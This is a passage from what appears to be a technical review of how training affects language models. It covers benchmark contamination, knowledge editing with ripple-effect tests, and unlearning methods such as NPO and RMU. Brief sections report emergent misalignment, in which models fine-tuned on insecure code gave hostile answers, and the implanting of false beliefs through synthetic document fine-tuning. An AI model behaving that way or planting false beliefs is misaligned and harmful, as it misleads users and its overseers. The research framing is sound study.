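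Further training can dilute the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark answers 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, then continued training on other text, using five times the amount that a standard rule recommends for a model of that size. The effect was still statistically significant for questions inserted 4 or 144 times but not for those inserted 12 or 36 times, probably because the groups of questions differed to begin with.

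### What rewording can and cannot detect

The part of a gain that disappears when questions are reworded is a natural estimate of memorisation, and its error rate is known for at least one model family. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers of 74 versions of Llama-2-7B, each of which another team had fine-tuned on a single benchmark under known conditions. They calculated the difference in accuracy between the original wording and a paraphrase, then subtracted the same difference for an untouched model.

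Versions trained on the original test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording. After only one pass through the questions, the advantage was 6.2 points. Two versions trained only on the benchmarks' official practice questions showed no advantage (−1.2 points).

On HellaSwag, a test in which models pick the most sensible ending for a short passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewriting had made the questions harder. Without the subtraction, Xiao and Cheng would have mistaken this drop for contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) adds that rewording affects answers in both directions, so a drop on paraphrases may partly reflect a model's general sensitivity to wording.

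Testing with paraphrases also fails to detect a model trained on paraphrases. In Xiao and Cheng's data, such models scored 9.1 points lower on the original wording than on the paraphrases, and the method detected none of them. They scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written questions of the same kind, and this gap revealed their training.

Whether training on paraphrases helps with the original questions seems to depend on the model. Wei and colleagues put paraphrases of MMLU questions into the training text, and the models still scored at chance on the originals, though models of that size and training scored only 25 to 28 percent on MMLU anyway. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that two models with 7 billion weights that take both images and text improved on the original questions after training on paraphrases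 that shared little wording with them.

Comparisons between models also depend on how unevenly contamination is spread. If a model has memorised a fraction m of the questions and would otherwise answer a fraction a correctly, it scores m + (1 − m)a, a gain of m(1 − a). With m = 0.3, a model that would otherwise get 60 percent scores 72, and one that would get 90 scores 93. Weaker models therefore gain more from the same leak, but in this simple case they can overtake stronger ones only by memorising more of the questions.

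Xiao and Cheng found little sign of that among 47 public models. Ranking the models by their scores on the original questions and on paraphrases gave almost the same order (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. When they added the deliberately contaminated versions to a ranking on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, one of them fell 17 places on the paraphrased questions. The public models may still all have inflated scores, because the method cannot detect contamination that affects every model equally.

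*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers insert some test questions into their training data at known rates. They could then measure how much exposure raises accuracy and correct the score accordingly. The paper tries this in simulations with Wei and colleagues' models, on 500-question tests with 30 percent of the questions contaminated. One correction, removing the contaminated questions, fails when they are harder than the rest, because the remaining test is then too easy.

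### Does fine-tuning change what a model can do?

Even when a gain carries over to new questions and formats, the training may have changed only how the attribute is expressed, by making the model more likely to use an ability it already had.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argued that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a "wrapper", a small change that redirects or hides them. Their evidence comes mainly from small models trained on artificial tasks, where they controlled which abilities a model started with.

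In one task, a model first learned to count the letters a, b and c in a string, with very little practice on b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always appeared exactly once more than a. The model could get every answer right by counting a and adding one, and it did well only on strings where that shortcut worked. Jain and colleagues tested in three ways whether the original ability to count a had survived:

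- They removed the neurons (individual computing units) that most interfered with the original task. After a low learning rate, meaning small adjustments to the weights at each step, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back much of the ability.
- They trained a simple linear classifier on the model's activations. It could usually recover the count of a, so the model was still computing it.
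- They fine-tuned the model again on the original task. It returned to perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had learned to count only b beforehand. When the model had practised b more during its original training, it needed 1,000 steps or fewer.

They found something similar in models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. After one version of this training, 12 percent of the stories had a twist. After 30 steps of training in the opposite direction, 56 percent did. A model that had never seen twists in its original training also started at 12 percent but reached only 31 percent. Because of this quick return, researchers use brief fine-tuning to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge.

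Later results partly support the wrapper claim. Spiesberger and colleagues raised Olmo 3's MuSR score by about 20 points by training it on duplicates of only 125 questions, which seems too few to teach a model to reason. The training more likely taught it to apply its existing reasoning ability to this kind of story.

Other results limit the claim. Jain and colleagues saw larger changes at higher learning rates, and they defined the wrapper for cases where the model already has a relevant ability. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on the separate practice problems that come with MATH. For models that had seen the test more than 10 times, this worsened predictions of the test solutions, while predictions on altered problems improved in 14 of 17 conditions. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently weakened stored material in these small models, though the researchers did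 not check whether it could be recovered quickly.

New facts about invented people avoid much of this ambiguity, because the model cannot have learned them beforehand. Wei and colleagues wrote biographies of such people and added them to the training text. They then gave the 8-billion-weight model a biography with one detail missing and asked it to choose that detail from several options. A model trained on exact copies got 100 percent right, and one trained on varied paraphrases got 89 percent. But the paraphrase-trained model did better when the question supplied only the person's name. Varied wording seems to have produced knowledge that the model could use more flexibly, even though it scored lower in the format closest to the original text.

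### When narrow training changes many behaviours

Narrow training sometimes changes much more than the researcher intended. In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers fine-tuned a chat model on programming answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

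In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. A model's activations on those questions before the narrow training could predict how well-behaved its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none gave strong runs that were better behaved in general while fitting the narrow training data equally well.

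This matters for benchmarks that combine many questions into a single score for "alignment" or "safety". If fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model worse on questions about power, medicine and honesty, that is weak evidence that one underlying disposition affects all of them, because the fine-tuning could have damaged several separate dispositions together.

A stricter test is whether the scores on different questions change in fixed proportions. Suppose a single attribute A affects the score on question i with strength λᵢ, so that a change ΔA in the attribute changes the score by λᵢΔA. If λᵢ is twice as large for one question as for another, the first score should change twice as much after any training that affects A. For example, if training on insecure code lowered the two scores by 40 and 20 points, training on harmful medical advice might lower them by less, but the ratio should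 still be two to one. If it lowered them by 10 and 30 points instead, a single attribute could not explain both results, and the combined score would hide an important difference.

The unevenness that Zhang and colleagues found does not settle this, since one attribute can affect answers to some questions more than others. It does make an average over many questions a poor summary of the effects of narrow training. It also complicates discriminant predictions. A researcher who trains a model on careless code might predict that its score on an honesty benchmark will stay flat, but the score could fall because the model has actually become less honest.

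### Coaching and practice in human testing

Psychologists have applied the same reasoning about proportions to intelligence tests. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of what the tests have in common. A test's g loading is how strongly its scores correlate with g. People usually score higher when they retake a cognitive test, though the gains level off after the third attempt. If practice raised g, scores should rise most on the tests with the highest g loadings.

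Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, concluded that score gains from retesting and training are not related to g. They thought this explained why such gains did not carry over to other cognitive tests or to outcomes outside testing that depend on g. Earlier evidence had seemed less one-sided. Te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve (2001), in *Practice and Coaching on IQ Tests: Quite a Lot of g*, examined the link between coaching and g loadings in two studies.

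Comparing loadings with gains is also fairly crude, because a typical set contains perhaps a dozen tests and the result can depend heavily on one or two of them. A later study, *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes*, followed several groups of people through repeated testing and fitted a statistical model of the underlying abilities. It also found that g did not account for the changes in scores.

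Spiesberger and colleagues found similar results in Olmo 3, whose scores rose on a benchmark but mostly not on related ones. These results show that it is unfair to compare a coached person with an uncoached one, or a contaminated model with a clean one. They do not show that intelligence tests fail to measure g in people who have not practised.

### Choosing the training material

These experiments suggest a procedure for a researcher who wants to raise an attribute without practising the test.

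1. **Start from the attribute.** List the facts or skills the attribute covers, and collect material on them from sources that have no connection with the benchmark. Where the benchmark allows it, use facts the model cannot already know. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides a dataset of invented knowledge for studying this kind of learning.
2. **Remove duplicates by meaning.** Spiesberger and colleagues found that none of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the semantic duplicates they had identified. A search by meaning, followed by a check of the closest matches, catches more.
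3. **Vary the wording and avoid the test's format.** Use several paraphrases of each fact, in ordinary prose. Leave out answer letters and anything else that rehearses the test.
4. **Hold out whole families of questions.** Wei and colleagues included a small language test in which many questions shared a first sentence. Their models got more than half of the supposedly unseen questions right, because related ones had been in the training text.
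5. **Train control copies.** One copy should practise the test's format on an unrelated subject, with the same amount of training. Another should train on the benchmark's own questions, to show what memorisation looks like in this model.
6. **Check for damage.** For *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), the researchers contaminated models and then confirmed that more than 90 percent of previously correct answers were still correct in most cases, and that the models predicted unrelated text about as well as before.
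7. **Test every copy on the same set of questions.** Include the originals, paraphrases, newly written questions, open-ended questions and neighbouring subjects. Count the attribute as raised only if the gain over the format copy also appears on the open-ended questions.

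## Editing single facts and asking related questions

Training a model on biology textbooks changes its knowledge of thousands of facts at once, so nobody can list every answer that should change. In knowledge editing, researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact. They can then list which other answers should change to match the new fact and which should stay the same.

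Suppose a model gives Ilya Sutskever, who was born in Russia, as OpenAI's chief scientist. Jakub Pachocki, who was born in Poland, has since taken over the job, and a researcher updates that fact in the model. A benchmark of multi-step reasoning might ask in which country OpenAI's chief scientist was born. A model that combines who holds the job with where he was born should now answer Poland. If it still answers Russia, the edit may have failed, or the model may never have used the chief scientist's name to reach its answer. In the second case, the question does not test multi-step reasoning in this model.

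### One edit from start to finish

Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever). To edit this fact, they keep the subject and relation and replace the object with Jakub Pachocki.

The best-known editing method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues. It changes a single matrix, W, in one of the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that transform the activations at each token separately. ROME treats W as a lookup table. The vector that goes into W is a key, which roughly stands for the subject, and the vector that comes out is a value, which carries what the model retrieves about that subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the procedure. For the OpenAI edit, it has three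 steps:

1. Run the model on "The chief scientist of OpenAI is" and record the vector that enters W at the last token of "OpenAI". This is the key, k\*.
2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Jakub Pachocki" when it replaces the output of W.
3. Change W so that the key k\* now produces the value v\*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + u dᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k\* and u = (v\* − Wk\*) / (dᵀk\*).

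- v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the researcher wants and the value W gives now.
- C summarises how keys vary across a large body of text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ plays down the directions in which the keys of many subjects vary, so d picks out what is distinctive about OpenAI's key.
- Dividing by dᵀk\* sets the size of the change. When k\* goes in, the output is Wk\* + u(dᵀk\*), which equals v\*.
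- u dᵀ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this simple pattern can reveal which layer somebody edited.

By the same formula, the edit changes the output for any other key k by the gap multiplied by dᵀk / dᵀk\*. In a toy case with two-number keys, suppose k\* = (1, 1) and keys usually vary four times as much in the first direction as in the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Then d = (0.25, 1) and dᵀk\* = 1.25. Another subject with the key (1, 0) receives 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 percent, of the change. Without C, it would receive 50 percent.

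The edit affects other questions to the extent that their keys resemble k\*, and nothing in this calculation represents the logical relations between facts. "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" names the same subject, so the edit could easily change its answer, which should stay the same. A question about "the company that makes ChatGPT" doesn't name the subject, so the edit may fail to affect it.

ROME also needs a layer to edit, and its default in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, is layer 6. Researchers chose that layer by causal tracing, in which they scramble the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best at about the layers where tracing pointed, and took this as evidence that they knew where the model stored its facts.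 *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, undermines that argument, finding that tracing a fact gives no useful indication of which layer is best to edit. Researchers can overwrite a fact at a layer where tracing does not place it, so a successful edit is poor evidence about where the model kept the fact.

### Other ways to change a fact

Editing methods differ mainly in what they change and in how much they try to protect.

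| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains on the new sentence and paraphrases of it, sometimes through small added matrices (LoRA) |
| MEMIT | Extends ROME to many facts at once, spread over a range of early layers |
| MEND | Uses a second network, trained beforehand, to turn the training signal into a local change |
| AlphaEdit | Restricts the change to directions that should leave a collection of other facts alone |
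| GRACE | Keeps the original weights and stores new facts in a separate memory |
| CaKE | Fine-tunes on the fact together with practice questions that use it in several steps |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Trains on thousands of generated articles and textbook passages that treat the fact as true |
| In-context editing | States the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights |

Fine-tuning on a single sentence is the crudest of these methods. When Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, the model always gave the new answer, but it also got nearly 90 percent of questions about neighbouring subjects wrong.

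Stating the fact in the prompt is the easiest method and often gives the best scores on related questions, but whether this changes what the model knows is less clear. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false facts. To test one of them, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Both tasks depend on the fact, but neither mentions it. The model used the false fact in these tasks after prompting or synthetic document fine-tuning, but largely failed to after AlphaEdit.

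They then pressured the models, for example by telling them to answer according to what they actually believed. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the model trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, except when it contradicted basic science. For example, a model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

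*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) counts a response as belief only if the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. By that standard, the original model, usually Qwen3-8B, believed prompted facts in 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. It often went along with a fact but almost always mentioned its source. Further training on documents about 10,000 other facts raised the rate to 86 percent for facts not seen in training, though these models still gave way under pushback more often than models trained on the specific fact.

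Putting a fact in the prompt mainly changes what the model expresses, which makes it a useful comparison for a weight edit. If the model answers a related question correctly when the new fact is in the prompt, the question is answerable and the model can do the reasoning. A wrong answer after a weight edit then probably comes from the edit.

### Six kinds of related question

The standard set of related questions comes from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They use "ripple effects" to mean the changes that should follow logically from an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers 2,000 facts recently added to the Wikidata database, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions on average.

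In the main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Each criterion gives a convergent or discriminant prediction about the answer to another question.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, because siblinghood is symmetric | Convergent |
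| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession | Convergent |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label | Convergent |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe | Convergent |
| Preservation | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Still includes Tyka Nelson | Discriminant |
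| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | Discriminant |

In compositionality I, the question names Prince, and the model has to combine his new sibling with a fact it had already learned about that sibling. In compositionality II, the model has to work out that the question is about Prince before it can use the edited fact. An edit that depends on recognising Prince's name should therefore work less well on compositionality II.

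Cohen and colleagues count only edits after which the model gives the new answer when asked directly. This is a weak manipulation check because it uses much the same question as the edit. They also keep only test questions whose underlying facts the model could state correctly before the edit.

### What the tests found

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, and average accuracy for each combination ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Accuracy on subject aliasing was nearly always 87 percent or higher. The results below are for GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the main models, on the four hardest criteria, averaged over the three groups of facts.

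| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

The last column shows perhaps the most serious problem. It covers facts that the model got right before the edits and that the edits should not have changed, so the unedited model would score 100 percent. After the edits, more than 60 percent of those answers were wrong.

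Cohen and colleagues examined 200 cases in which the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, edited with ROME, failed on related questions. The model gave the original answer in 20.5 percent of them. In 45 percent it avoided answering, with text such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. A benchmark that only checks whether the old answer is gone would therefore count most of these failures as successful propagation.

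In-context editing, which here meant starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, did best overall. It beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. But a high average over the six criteria can hide a low score on one of them. GPT-3 with the new fact in its prompt averaged 77.7 percent on popular subjects but got only 31.0 percent on logical generalisation. The average also mixes convergent and discriminant tests, so a method can gain points by changing very little.

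These models are old, so the *RippleEdits* results for particular methods are now mostly of historical interest. The gap it found also appears in newer comparisons, though some of them use old models too. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), edits to the weights and edits in the prompt both had high success rates, but accuracy on multi-step questions was much lower, especially in smaller models. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) builds its multi-step questions from explicit rules, and ROME and fine-tuning do poorly on them. KN, a method that targets individual neurons, does better.

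Many such tests use questions that the model may already answer correctly. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama2-7B correctly answered 47 percent of the questions in one popular editing dataset before any editing, so a high score afterwards was weak evidence that the edit had worked. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, uses only facts that a given model gets wrong, about 2,000 for each of three models. A version of fine-tuning that had scored about 100 percent on the older datasets corrected only around 60 percent of these errors on two of the models.

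HalluEditBench measures portability, the share of related questions that a model answers in line with an edit, using questions that take one to six steps. A one-step question asks for the edited fact itself, such as who OpenAI's chief scientist is, and a two-step question asks where that person was born. Accuracy fell sharply for every method between one step and several. Although the edits corrected the fact itself, most methods did worse than the unedited model on the multi-step questions, and only in-context editing did slightly better.

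Locality, the share of unrelated answers that an edit leaves unchanged, was also poor. Huang and colleagues tested it with other questions about the same subject, such as who OpenAI's CEO is. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, five of the seven methods changed more than 60 percent of these answers. The ranking of methods by locality differed a lot between models, so a method that is precise in one model may not be precise in another.

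### Separating wanted from unwanted ripples

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, split the questions in RippleEdits into those about facts that should change after an edit and those about facts that should stay the same. The positive ripple rate is the share of the first group that changes to the right new answer. The negative ripple rate is the share of the second group that goes from right to wrong. They calculated both rates for five editing methods on GPT-J.

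| Method | Positive ripple rate | Negative ripple rate |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, the edits updated 63 percent of the facts they should have updated and broke 65 percent of those they should have left alone. The second figure may understate the lost knowledge, because its denominator includes facts the model did not know before the edit. AlphaEdit, which is meant to protect other facts, broke the largest share of the facts it should have left alone. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to work out what an edit implies, was the only method that caused more wanted than unwanted changes to other facts.

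A reported propagation score of 60 percent therefore means little without the corresponding discriminant score. We would also expect these rates if edits spread partly between facts with similar internal representations, whether or not the facts are logically connected. Huang and colleagues found some support for this. Edits broke more facts when the facts to preserve were crowded together in the model's key space. They describe the pattern as correlational because they did not vary the crowding experimentally.

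Their own method plans changes to a group of linked facts together and rejects some edits that look risky. On LLaMA3-8B it scored 72.1 percent on logical generalisation and 72.4 percent on relation specificity, compared with 60.5 and 55.7 for AlphaEdit. But in this comparison they gave every method the linked facts along with the original edit, so the scores measure how well a method can write several connected facts at once, not whether a model worked out the consequences of one.

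### Why a linked answer may not move

If a model states an edited fact correctly but answers a related question as if the fact had not changed, the cause could be the edit, the way the model stores facts, or the benchmark.

**The edit may have changed only one way of answering.** *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers the most detailed evidence for this. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on facts from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that chain several facts together. For example, a model might be trained on the new fact that a woman is a citizen of Japan, then asked who her country's head of state is. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time, and before the edits they could recall 86 to 91 percent of the facts needed for the second step. They still answered only about 30 percent of such two-step questions correctly. The unedited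 models answered 51 to 55 percent of the same chains correctly using the old facts, so part of the difficulty existed before the edit.

Shi then replaced the activations at the words that refer to the intermediate entity, such as "the country she is a citizen of", with those the unedited model produces when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On fill-in-the-blank questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent for every earlier method he tested this way. Using activations for the old country or an unrelated entity instead gave at most 20 percent.

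The models could therefore do the second step. Fine-tuning had trained them to answer "Japan" when asked directly, but had hardly changed what they represented at the point in the longer question where the second step needed that information. The results also support the benchmark, because the answers to many of these questions depended on the intermediate entity, as they should in a test of multi-step reasoning.

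AlphaEdit failed in a different way. Models edited with it correctly answered 46 to 53 percent of the questions that named the edited subject, but only 2 to 12 percent of those in which they had to identify the subject first. The ROME formula would lead us to expect this of an edit tied to the subject's name.

Shi's method trains the model so that its representation of the phrase for the intermediate entity matches its representation of the entity's name. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 71 percent of the two-step questions, compared with 54 percent for the unedited model on the original facts. This is impressive but awkward for validation, because a model that combines an edited fact more reliably than facts it learned normally is a poor stand-in for a model that just knows something different. The result also comes from a preprint proposing the method that performed best.

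**The model may store the linked facts separately.** Training text could contain the sentence "OpenAI's chief scientist was born in Russia" many times. A model can then store that as its own fact and keep answering "Russia" even if it has fully learned that Pachocki has the job. The model would be inconsistent, but this wouldn't necessarily count against a benchmark of what it knows, because it does hold both beliefs. The mistake would be predicting that changing one belief must change the other.

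Letting the model write out its reasoning is one way to get around a stored answer. If Shi's models stated the intermediate fact first and then looked up the second, their accuracy could be as high as 83 to 91 percent, assuming that errors in the two steps are independent. But the written steps need checking too. *CRANE* (2026) reports that existing editing methods fail in three ways on reasoning models that take images as well as text, and that the usual metrics miss these failures because they don't evaluate the reasoning. It adds a check of whether the model used the intermediate entity.

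**The benchmark may reward recalled answers.** Before editing, the models in HalluEditBench got the first step wrong by design, yet they correctly answered some questions with two to six steps. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised those answers. Some could also be lucky guesses, since a question about a country of birth has few likely answers. Either way, a correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that the model reasoned through the steps.

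The mix of questions can also make an edit seem to have spread further than it did. In 241 of the 300 MQuAKE test cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, the final answer was the newly edited object, which fine-tuning trains the model to say. Plain fine-tuning got 81 to 89 percent of such questions right across the three models. Combining 241 questions at 81 percent with the other 59 at 30 percent gives about 71 percent, which matches the overall score Shi reports for fine-tuning on that model. A reader who saw only the 71 percent would conclude that the edit had mostly spread.

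The table sets out measurements that help to tell the explanations apart.

| Measurement | Edit changed one way of answering | Linked answer stored separately | Benchmark rewards recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the edited fact in new wordings and practical tasks | Old fact often returns | New fact holds | New fact holds |
| Linked question after replacing the activations for the intermediate entity | New answer | Old answer mostly stays | Old answer mostly stays |
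| Unedited model on chains whose first step it gets wrong | Near guessing | Above guessing where it has stored the answer | Above guessing |
| Unedited model on new chains of invented facts, stated in the prompt | About as good as on the benchmark | About as good as on the benchmark | Much worse than on the benchmark |

The last two explanations overlap, because a model can only recall an answer that it has stored. They differ in whether the model could also have worked the answer out. Chains of invented facts test this, since no training text could have contained the answers. A model that can reason through them but still gives an outdated answer about OpenAI has inconsistent beliefs. If a model cannot reason through them, its benchmark score probably depended heavily on memory.

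### Which answers ought to change

All these measurements assume that the researcher knows which answers should follow from an edit, which is often unclear. Cohen and colleagues point out that changing Rome's country from Italy to France would affect the location of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else. They call the number of facts that an edit affects its severity, and they think it may explain why edits to popular subjects carry over less well to related facts. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

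Some consequences of an edit are only probable. If Lionel Messi joins a team in Miami, he has very likely moved to the United States, but not necessarily. Other edits leave the consequences open. For example, Slocum and colleagues ask whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of Earth's year, or whether something else would keep it the same. To deal with this, they write several paragraphs about a world in which the false fact is true, including its implications, and generate the training documents from that description.

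Even the example of Prince's sibling is ambiguous. To illustrate relation specificity, Cohen and colleagues say that the edit should not change Prince's mother. But under one of their logical rules, siblings have the same mother. Applying that rule to Prince and his new sibling, Carminowe, could change either Prince's mother to Carminowe's or Carminowe's mother to Prince's, and the edit doesn't determine which.

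A natural answer is that the model should give up the belief it holds less firmly. Suppose it is 99 percent sure who Prince's mother is and 60 percent sure who Carminowe's is, that these beliefs are independent, and that the new fact means the two men have one mother in common. Both beliefs cannot then be true. That leaves three possibilities:

- The model is right about Prince's mother and wrong about Carminowe's: 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.396.
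- It is wrong about Prince's and right about Carminowe's: 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006.
- It is wrong about both: 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004.

These add up to 0.406. Dividing each by that total shows that the model should remain about 97.5 percent sure of Prince's mother, while its confidence about Carminowe's should fall from 60 percent to 1.5 percent. If the starting confidences were reversed, the opposite answer would be correct, so a single answer key cannot be correct for every model.

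In *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues treat editing as belief revision, a problem philosophers have long studied without agreeing on a solution. They compare edited models with an idealised reasoner that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. This gives a clear standard, but only when the researchers control what the reasoner has seen. Nobody has a record of the evidence behind all the beliefs of a large model trained on web text.

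Researchers can check their lists of related facts and leave out the doubtful ones. Huang and colleagues (2026) audited the related facts for 200 edits from each of three datasets. In RippleEdits, about 95 percent of the facts they had marked for change were correct, as were 97 percent of those they had marked to stay the same. However, only 92.5 percent of the groups of related facts were free of errors and conflicts, and only 87 percent were in another dataset, ZsRE. An edit that fails a few of its predictions may therefore have been judged against a wrong answer.

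Expected answers are much easier to defend when the facts are about invented people. Shi also used a benchmark that links fictional people to real things. For example, a woman called Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at a particular bridge, and the question is which city she works in. Two models answered 66 and 67 percent of such questions correctly when the prompt named the real entity, but only 11 and 17 percent after fine-tuning on the facts about the people. The models had no earlier beliefs about Zara that could interfere, and there is little room for dispute about the right answer, which is the city where the bridge stands.

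## Unlearning knowledge and testing whether it comes back

Researchers can check an edited model by asking for the new answer, but unlearning doesn't give the model a new answer to check. If a model stops giving the dates of 20th-century events, it may have lost them, or it may still contain them but not produce them. Jain and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models regained old abilities faster than models that had never had them, which suggests a way to tell. Researchers therefore retrain an unlearned model on some of the missing facts and check whether the others come back too.

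### Removing documents and removing concepts

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had been retrained from scratch without the unwanted material. Retraining a large model costs too much, so most researchers settle for a looser goal. The model should lose what it learned from the forget set, the material they want to remove, and keep everything else.

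Some unlearning requests concern particular texts, such as a copyrighted book or somebody's private details. Others concern everything about a person, a subject or an ability. The two kinds should affect benchmark scores differently. Suppose a model learned biology from thousands of sources and scores 800 on a biology benchmark. If a researcher removes the influence of one textbook, the score should barely move, because a model retrained without that book would know nearly as much biology. A large fall would mean the unlearning had gone too far. If the researcher wants to remove biology itself, the score should fall towards 250, wherever the model learned the subject.

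| Benchmark | Material | What should disappear | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) | Questions and answers about 200 invented authors | The influence of those texts | Researchers fine-tune it on the material first |
| MUSE | News articles and books | The influence of those texts | Researchers fine-tune it on the material first |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge | The knowledge itself | Its original training |

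In TOFU the two kinds of request are equivalent, because an invented author appears in no other document. However, Fan and colleagues found that the initial fine-tuning for TOFU and MUSE already makes models substantially worse at following instructions, so it is hard to judge how much damage unlearning adds. WMDP avoids that problem, but nobody can list the documents a model learned the answers from.

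### How the training works

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms:

L = α₁ × L(forget) + α₂ × L(retain)

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The second rises as the model drifts from its original behaviour on material it should keep. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between the terms.

**Gradient ascent** is the simplest choice for the first term:

L(forget) = average of log π(x) over the forget set,

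where π(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Ordinary training raises this number, and gradient ascent lowers it. But a logarithm has no lower limit. The training can always reduce the term further by making an already improbable text still less probable, and it often pushes so hard that the model collapses.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** adds a brake. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, so that r starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. The term is

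L(forget) = average of −(2/β) log σ(−β log r), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Substituting for σ turns this into (2/β) log(1 + r^β), which approaches zero as r shrinks. Its slope with respect to log π(x) is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), whereas the slope for gradient ascent is always 1. When a text has become a hundred times less likely, the NPO slope is 2 percent of its original value with β = 1 and 77 percent with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues chose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which may help explain why their NPO model produced meaningless strings.

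**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the activations:

L(forget) = average of ‖h − c·u‖²,

where h is the activation at one token of the forget set, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. The retain term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that RMU does much the same as the other two methods. If we add a small random displacement v to an activation z, the model's average loss on the text becomes approximately

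loss(z) + (μ/2) × Tr(H),

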